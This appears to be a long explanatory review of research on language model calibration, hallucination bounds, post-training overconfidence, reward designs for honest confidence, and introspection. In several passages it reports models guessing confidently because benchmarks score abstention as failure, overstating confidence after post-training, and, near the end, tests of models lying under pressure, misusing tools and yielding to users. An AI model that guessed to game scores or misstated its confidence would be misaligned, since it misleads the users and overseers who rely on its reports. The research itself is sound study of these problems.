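The first step links calibration to the loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. Somebody who knew none of the answers could still improve the model by multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer on those questions by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. However many wordings there were, the top answer's share would fall from 70% to 60% and the average loss would fall by 0.023, as in the yes/no example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no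 adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, a property they call local loss optimality. A model can have this property while knowing very little, since it rules out only one type of improvement. They also prove that a model is nearly calibrated when such adjustments would barely lower its loss.

In the second step, they assume that pretraining has already made every adjustment of this kind that the model could easily learn. A 2024 theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues supports this assumption. It shows, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments would further reduce the loss of the lowest-loss network of a slightly larger size. Pretraining may not find that network in practice, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

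The third step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. Because a model writes one token at a time, it can make a Paris answer less likely only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the change is simple if the model can estimate, at each point, how likely its answer is to end up in the largest group. With *g* as that likelihood after a given token, the example requires multiplying the token's probability by 1 − 0.357*g* and then rescaling:

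| First token | Chance of ending with Paris (*g*) | Multiplier | Change after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 100% | 0.643 | Falls by a seventh |
| "It's" | 70% | 0.750 | None |
| "Rome" | 0% | 1.000 | Rises by a third |

"It's" does not change because it leaves the answer as open as before. The proof shows that a small addition to the model could make the adjustment, but not that training would produce it.

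Together, the steps predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can estimate the spread of its own answers before it writes the first token. This condition doesn't depend on which answer is right, so researchers can check it without an answer key. The prediction as a whole remains a conjecture, and it applies only to questions similar to the training text.

### What the experiments found

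Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were grade-school math problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level math problems (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and factual questions selected to be hard for GPT models (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples, which led the model to answer with a short phrase, with a full sentence or, on the math problems, after reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They grouped the answers by simple text matching or, where that was not enough, with another language model.

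Base models that answered without reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, whether they answered in a phrase or a full sentence. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. The absence of a size effect fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers, however poor they are, though Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

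Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, most often through overconfidence. One comparison used the Mistral-7B base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO replaces it. The result is also evidence against blaming post-training as a whole. But the comparison covers only one line of models, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new loss.

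The researchers also tested the theory's condition. They added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict each model's spread of final answers from the question alone. With three answer styles, this gave 15 results on GSM8K. Models whose answers the adapter could predict well were also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor in every result where the model reasoned first and in one other, where the smallest model answered in full sentences. Much of the correlation therefore repeats the contrast between reasoning first and answering directly. The smallest model's result is more informative, because its prediction and calibration were poor without reasoning.

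When base models reasoned before answering math problems, they became underconfident. Suppose a model works through a problem 50 times, reaching the right answer 30 times and making various mistakes the other 20. Its most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 60%. If almost all problems turn out this way, its most common answer will almost always be right, with a confidence of about 60%. The model could lower its loss by putting more probability on that answer, but it cannot predict what the answer will be before it has done the reasoning. The theory explains why the error isn't corrected, but not its direction, which depends on how the samples are spread across answers.

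The same base models were calibrated on math problems when they answered immediately, so the subject matter did not cause the miscalibration. Their miscalibration when they reason first is an important exception, because current models do much of their work that way. When base models reason first on these problems, they are underconfident in their most common answer.

The results do not cover every sense of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling, and they would expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions about misconceptions are unlike ordinary questions. They did not test confidence stated in words, which is often poorly calibrated in base models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses "calibration" to mean that a model's generated text is as unpredictable as its loss on real text implies. Base models had errors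 on that measure too, and instruction tuning reduced them in most model families.

Calibration doesn't guarantee consistency either. A model that is always 70% confident could get 70% of a set of questions right, then get 70% right again after rewording but miss a different 30%. It would be perfectly calibrated under both wordings, yet it would answer 60% of the questions correctly under only one wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping from Meaning* that the spread of a model's answers to one wording may therefore misrepresent its uncertainty about the question itself. They compared six samples from one wording with one sample from each of six paraphrases. The paraphrases gave uncertainty scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that some of a model's uncertainty is visible only when the wording varies.

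### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Kalai and colleagues base their claim that error-free text would still lead to falsehoods on a proof about calibrated models. The proof turns the model into a classifier. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| as their sizes. In a test called Is-It-Valid, half the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from *E*. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The bound is

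err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures one form of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. One is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so accepted errors are at least twice as common in its output as in the test.

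The other failure is to reject a valid statement. Suppose that 30% of real text lies below the threshold. Since valid statements make up half the test, this adds 15 points to the misclassification rate. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, because there are at most |*V*| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the 30% must be false. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

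Pretraining keeps δ small for the same reason it corrects overconfidence. Scaling the probability of everything above the threshold up or down initially changes the loss at a rate of δ, so training can lower the loss whenever there is a gap. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than a low expected calibration error, because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

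A birthday that never appears in the training text illustrates the bound. The version for questions has the same form, but counts the valid and wrong answers to each question. Leaving aside "I don't know", a birthday question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

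If the model always replied "I don't know", it would make no errors. But all its output would lie above the threshold, while the real text, which gives dates, would lie below it. δ would therefore equal 1, and cross-entropy would heavily penalise the model for giving the real text no probability.

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face such unknown facts. Suppose a training text contains ten birthday statements: four about Einstein, four about Darwin and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten statements concern people who appear only once, so the method estimates that 20% of further birthday statements will concern people who do not appear in the text at all. The model may well have memorised the two obscure birthdays, but the method uses them only to estimate how much is missing from the text.

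For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, this leads to a second bound. With *sr* as the share of training statements whose fact appears once, *N* as the number of statements and |*E*| now as the number of wrong answers to each question, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them about people who appear once, and δ at zero, this gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, so at least 18% of the model's birthday answers will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound is much looser for smaller datasets, and with a million statements the minimum error rate it gives is only about 8%. Both figures assume that people ask about each birthday as often as it appears in the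 training text, so a user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

The calibrated model in that proof shows how these errors can coexist with self-knowledge. It gives the correct date for every birthday in its training text. For anyone else, it answers "I don't know" as often as that answer is given in the text, and otherwise picks a date at random. If a researcher asked it for the same unknown birthday 50 times and it gave 50 dates, the most common one would probably appear only twice, for a semantic confidence of 4%. That low score would show that the model was guessing, but a user who asked once and got a date would see no sign of doubt.

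The bound does not fully account for falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the new proof extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is anything the source of the training text could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be "hallucinating" if it wrote a true sentence absent from Wikipedia. The newer proof lets researchers define errors as falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains none. It therefore does not cover popular misconceptions, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further.

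Some errors also occur because a model is poorly suited to the task, even though the facts are easy to learn. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Counting letters is difficult because the model processes text as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

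The proof applies to any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, so replacing next-token prediction with another such method would not remove these errors. A system that does not have to match that distribution can avoid them. For example, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a language model toward this behavior, although they argue that tests that reward guessing work against it.

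## How does later training change calibration?

Post-training usually makes a language model's answer probabilities less well calibrated, even as it improves the answers. Early evidence comes from the GPT-4 charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI's technical report, which show that reinforcement learning worsened the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The charts cover only one model, though, and don't show which part of the training caused the decline.

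Later reports have mostly left calibration out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine of them, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each gave results on dozens of other tests but no calibration figure. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open-weight models.

### Six models before and after

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison of base and post-trained models. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, to test six models whose developers released both versions. Each post-trained model took the test twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's replies. This let the researchers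 measure the effect of the training separately from the effect of the format.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
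| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised calibration error by 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points and then another 1.1. Higher accuracy alone would make an overconfident model better calibrated, so the models' confidence must have risen by more than their accuracy.

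The damage varied widely between models. On the plain prompt, post-training raised calibration error by only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, about what it would score if it were certain of every answer. Post-training therefore doesn't always cause serious miscalibration, and the effect evidently depends on the model and how it was trained. Because each developer combined several methods, the comparison can't show which of them was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison points to preference training more than to supervised fine-tuning.

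### Confidence in words

The same researchers also showed each model the four options to a question, one at a time, and asked how confident it was that the option was right. They recorded confidence in three ways, as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Since only one option in four is right, a model that always gave 100% would have an ECE of 0.75.

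The base models made large errors when they stated their confidence as a percentage, between 0.17 and 0.52. Their P(True) on the same options was much better, with errors between 0.02 and 0.19. For example, the Gemma 3 27B base model had an error of 0.04 for P(True) and 0.52 for its stated percentages. We would expect this if base models copy how people write about their confidence.

Post-training also made the percentages worse, raising their average error from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the post-trained models with the chat template. Whether overconfidence comes from later training therefore depends on the kind of confidence. The answer probabilities had been good and worsened mostly during later training, while the percentages were already poor when pretraining ended.

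Katherine Tian and others reported in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF was better calibrated than their probabilities. In the newer test, stated percentages were worse than P(True) for all six post-trained models. The results may differ because the newer test asked about wrong options as well as the model's preferred answer, which reveals when a model gives high figures to everything.

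The four options are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, the totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked.

### A bias towards its own answers

Those totals were lower, about 135% to 243%, when the same options appeared in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the difference "ownership bias". On average, putting the same option in the assistant's turn instead of the user's raised a model's confidence in it by 15.8 percentage points as measured by P(True), 18.1 points in stated percentages and 26.8 points in phrases. The researchers also placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so apparent authorship was enough to raise its confidence.

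The bias is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce, since a tendency to agree with the user would have made models more confident in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own process, as though it would not have given an answer without good reason, but this is a guess about the mechanism. Pretraining text could also be a source, since people who have just answered a question tend to stand by what they said. The experiment relied on the chat format, so it doesn't show whether base models have a similar bias.

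It does suggest a simple remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered the average ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26 on MMLU. Some of that gain was easy to get because three-quarters of the options were wrong, so lowering confidence across the board would reduce the error. The effect persisted on grade-school math problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, where the average differences ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. GPT-5.2 had the bias too. When the answer appeared as its own, its confidence was 7.6 points higher as measured by P(True) and 22.2 points higher when expressed in phrases.

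The remedy does less to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers plotted the models' confidence in right and wrong answers separately, the two distributions mostly overlapped.

### Why confidence rises

One proposed cause of overconfidence is a bias in the reward models used in RLHF. Jixuan Leng and others found in 2025 that these models tend to give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not they are right. Suppose a reward model gives one point for a right answer and an extra 0.2 for a confident tone, even if the answer is wrong. A language model then scores highest by sounding confident, even when its answer is likely to be wrong, so training will make the confident tone more common on every kind of question. If this is the main cause, the remedy is a better reward model, and Leng and colleagues proposed calibrating it.

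Another cause affects the answer probabilities themselves. Suppose that a model can give answer A, which is right 60% of the time in cases like this one, or answer B, which is right the other 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if training gives one point for a right answer, and the model answers A with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*

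This keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. The model then gives A a probability close to 100% and answers A every time, but it is right only 60% of the time.

For the developer this is an improvement, because a model that chose A only 60% of the time would be right in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). The training improves the answers by removing the information about how uncertain they were. Jiancong Xiao and others (2025) call a similar effect in preference training "preference collapse", in which a model learns to ignore alternatives that may be correct. Developers can limit it by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, though this lowers the reward somewhat.

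After post-training, a model's overconfidence varies by subject, so a user who doesn't know how it varies can't correct for it by discounting everything the model says by a fixed amount. Temperature scaling divides the scores from which a model computes its probabilities by a constant, called the temperature. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds and turns 90% confidence into 75%. This could undo the overconfidence if post-training sharpened all probabilities by the same amount, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, point out that a temperature chosen for one subject generally doesn't suit another.

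Supervised fine-tuning may also contribute when its example answers contain facts the model has not learned. Kalai and colleagues cite Zorik Gekhman and others (2024), who found that fine-tuning on new information can reduce false answers at first and then increase them. But preference training reduces some false answers, including conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. A post-trained model can therefore make fewer false statements than its base model while giving less warning of the ones it still makes.

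### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' main argument about post-training is that the tests developers want their models to do well on reward guessing. Most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Giving an answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model should always guess.

Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model abstains on those 40 questions and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70, so it ranks higher on the leaderboard even though it also gives 30 false answers.

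Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The exception was WildBench, whose graders use a ten-point scale, but even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with false details. They therefore think that adding more tests for false answers won't help much, because a model that does well on those tests would still lose points on all the others.

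Their proposal is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With *p* as the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

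*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

The expected score for an answer is zero when *p* is 0.75. An answer gains 0.6 points on average at 90% confidence and loses 0.6 at 60%. The guessing model in the example would now score 70 − 90 = −20, while the model that abstained would still score 60.

Stating the threshold matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. If the instructions omit it, a cautious model will score best under one penalty and a bolder model under another. With the threshold in the prompt, the same model can adjust its caution and score best under every penalty. Some exams for people already work similarly, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, and several American tests used to.

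The arithmetic correctly describes an incentive, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much test scores influence developers' training decisions. The argument is most direct for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the test's scoring rule is usually also the training signal. The incentive could explain why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they sound certain, because "30 September" and "perhaps 30 September" earn the same point under this scoring.

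### A reward for honest confidence

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward should reduce it. There were early signs that models could learn to state their confidence. In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans, who also wrote TruthfulQA, fine-tuned GPT-3 to do so, using its actual accuracy as the target, and its figures came to follow its accuracy fairly well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the idea into reinforcement learning. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence *q*. The reward is

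reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the squared error used in the Brier score.

The model's average score is highest when it states the true probability that its answer is right. Suppose that probability is 60%. If the model states 60%, it scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. If it states 50%, it averages 0.35.

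The reward also has to discourage the model from choosing answers just because their confidence is easy to get right. If the reward consisted only of a penalty for squared error, the model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues note that two earlier methods trained models on calibration alone and had this weakness. If the reward also includes a point for a right answer, a model that accurately states its chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*² on average. That is 0.36 for the 60% answer and 0 for the absurd one, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right.

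This depends on how heavily the reward penalises inaccurate confidence. A logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining also favours honest confidence figures, but it would subtract an average of 0.67 from the 60% answer's score. With the 0.6 points for being right, the total would be −0.07, so the absurd answer would score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward works with the Brier penalty and with other suitably bounded penalties.

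They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers, on HotpotQA and on six tests of other knowledge and skills:

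| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only because the model got many more questions right. The trained model was wrong 37% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration was worse than the base model's.

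The base model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 on HotpotQA, so it gave almost no information about which answers were right. This is a second piece of evidence, from a different research group and a different kind of question, that stated confidence is already poor when pretraining ends.

The Brier term cut the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement partly carried over to the other tests, where the ECE was 0.21, roughly half that of the base model. The researchers acknowledge that this is still large. The model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more than 100% on other tests.

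Training on 15,000 math problems gave similar results. On math, the Brier term reduced the ECE to 0.10, from 0.26 with ordinary reinforcement learning. On other subjects, the ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.45 for the base model. Another version was first fine-tuned on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. Its ECE on other subjects was lower still, at 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, four points below the base model's. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

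The separate classifier, another copy of the Qwen base model trained to judge whether the first model's answers were right, did nearly as well as the Brier term on HotpotQA. Like Kadavath and colleagues' work on P(IK), this suggests that a pretrained model already has much of what it needs to judge an answer and mainly has to learn to report that judgement, although the labelled answers may also have taught it something new. ECE alone can mislead, as a simpler classifier that only read the first model's internal state shows. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.10 because its confidence scores were right on average, but its AUROC was just 0.55, so the scores were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

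### Training without an answer key

The methods above need answers already marked right or wrong, and van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) note that calibration fine-tuning by Sanyam Kapoor and others (2024) does too. Their paper, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, presents a method that needs no marked answers. For each question, the model writes ten responses, each starting with a different one of its ten most likely first tokens. The researchers measure the gap in probability between the model's top two choices at each token of each response's final answer. If those choices have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the gap is 0.85. The researchers then run preference training, treating the responses with larger gaps as the preferred ones.

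Rewarding confidence seems an odd way to treat overconfidence, and the results were mixed. The best result came from Gemma 2 2B on ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions. Training with a reward model reduced its ECE from 0.161 to 0.051, while training the same model with DPO raised it to 0.188. But Gemma got 97% of these questions right before the training, so it couldn't have been very overconfident. Most of its initial error must have been underconfidence, which a reward for confidence should correct.

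With self-feedback, a Qwen2.5 7B model's ECE on grade-school math fell only from 0.429 to 0.419, even though accuracy rose by five points. If its confidence had stayed the same, the accuracy gain should have reduced ECE by more, so the model was at least as overconfident as before. Self-feedback therefore looks more promising as a way to improve answers than as a general remedy for overconfidence. Ordinary RLHF did worse in the same experiments. It raised the ECE of both Qwen and Gemma on both math tests, including from 0.429 to 0.512 for Qwen on grade-school math.

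Jin and colleagues do the opposite, training models to spread their probabilities more evenly. Fine-tuning on right answers keeps the model accurate. A second process, which doesn't need the right answers, adjusts the training loss so that the model's predictions on a separate set of questions become less concentrated. They tested the method on four models that had become overconfident after RLHF or DPO, and report good calibration, with the clearest advantage over other methods on subjects outside the training data. The method assumes that the model starts out overconfident, so it would presumably worsen calibration for Gemma on ARC Easy, or for base models that reason before they answer math questions, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be underconfident.

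"Calibration" can also mean the ability to produce random outputs at the right frequencies. If a user asks 1,000 times for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up about 100 times, but language models tend to give a few numbers too often. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw numbers from 24 kinds of probability distribution. They tested two methods, training on the exact probability of each possible next token and ordinary next-token training on numbers drawn from the right distribution.

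Both versions worked, typically cutting the error on 12 new kinds of distribution to between a quarter and a half of its original level. The models also gave more varied answers when asked to name a random city or animal, though some got worse at arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues state explicitly that this isn't calibration about knowledge. A model could produce perfectly random numbers and still fail to identify which of its factual answers are wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning, as few as 189 updates, can reshape output probabilities well beyond the examples in the training data.

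### Does reasoning help?

Findings about reasoning models appear to conflict. Kirichenko and others (2025) built AbstentionBench to test whether models decline questions that they can't answer. Models did poorly, and training them to reason often made them worse. But Yoon and others (2025) found that reasoning models can improve their calibration by thinking at length before they state their confidence. Mei and others found that reasoning models were overconfident and that deeper reasoning could make them more so, but that looking back over their own reasoning could help.

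Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish abstention from calibration. A model might output an accurate confidence of 30% and still answer a question it should decline. It would then do well on calibration but badly on AbstentionBench.

Damani and colleagues varied the reward and the reasoning separately. Their model with ordinary reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.46 on the six other tests. When they asked it to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE fell to 0.39. The model with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.21 when it discussed its uncertainty and 0.26 when they told it not to. Discussing uncertainty lowered the error for both models, but changing the reward lowered it much more. On this evidence, Kirichenko and Yoon can both be right, because reasoning can reveal that an answer might be wrong, but training that rewards only right answers doesn't reward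 a model for reporting that doubt. All these figures come from one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

Reasoning also makes answer probabilities less useful as a measure of confidence. A model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so it gives that answer a high probability when writing it out, whether or not the reasoning was sound. On HotpotQA, the answer probabilities of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.36, almost as bad as that of its stated confidence. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, so they contained information that the stated confidence lacked.

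### Current frontier models

Developers of the strongest models publish some figures on false answers and abstention. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions on a multilingual test of facts, the lowest rate among the models compared, and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. If all the remaining answers were right, the model was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted. The figures don't show how confident it was in those answers, so they can't establish the summary's claim that the model is well calibrated.

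Accuracy and caution have not improved together. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, came first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked only 15th on how often models answer wrongly when they could have refused or admitted ignorance. It still had the best overall score, which balances the two measures. In the same month, Anthropic described false answers as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, so the trend varies between models, even at one company.

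In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The usual scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, would have shown an improvement.

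## Can a model report facts about itself?

A well-calibrated model may still be unable to describe itself. Predicting its own behaviour, such as whether it would abandon a correct answer when a user objects, is a different ability from calibration. Reporting an internal state, such as which concept is active in the network at a given moment, is also different from calibration.

A model can make a true statement about itself without having either ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own design. For a report to count as introspection, Lindsey requires, among other things, that the report would change if the internal state were different.

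### The privileged-access test

People usually know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while anyone else has to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. Researchers test for privileged access by checking whether a model can report a fact about itself better than another model with the same evidence. If the second model does equally well, the first may have inferred the fact from that evidence.

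Some apparent introspection fails this test. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) had a model estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a different model that reads the same text can estimate the temperature just as accurately. Zakharova makes a related philosophical objection in *Missing the Subject*. People who feel pain can't be mistaken about whose pain it is, but a judgement based on public text could just as easily be about another system. Zakharova also argues that introspection requires a subject that persists through time, which would rule out current models however well they did on tests.

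Felix Binder and others (2024) found better evidence of privileged access. They fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's replies, but the first model still predicted itself more accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the first model might do this by simulating its own reply. That would still be privileged access, because the second model has different parameters and can't run the same simulation.

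However, the two models may have differed in other ways. Suppose model A gives short answers and by default predicts that every model will, while model B predicts long ones. After identical training on A's replies, A may still predict them better because its default happens to be right. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by including near-identical versions of one model that began training from different random numbers.

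The researchers tested knowledge of language because they could measure it directly. If a model gives "The keys are lost" 20 times the probability of "The keys is lost", the strength of its preference is ln 20, or 3.0. They also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one reply over another. They then calculated how closely each model's stated preferences followed its own probabilities and those of every other model.

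The experiment covered 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The main analysis used 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model judges alike can't reveal self-knowledge. Within a single model, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no more closely than they matched the probabilities of nearly identical models. The result was the same when models had to choose which of two words better continued a text, even though pretraining had trained them to predict how texts continue.

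The models judged grammar well by either method, so they evidently understood the questions. The study tested both base and post-trained models and found no sign that pretraining or post-training gave them privileged access. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Users and developers are more likely to ask a model how it would behave than what probability it assigns to a sentence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine tests on nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. The tests covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user's objections. Each test included many situations, and they measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each situation.

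They then compared several ways of predicting those rates. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly with the measured rates, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
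| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. Yet models do behave differently from one another. On tests of whether agents follow a policy, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The models' answers about themselves therefore missed facts about their own behaviour that don't apply to agents in general.

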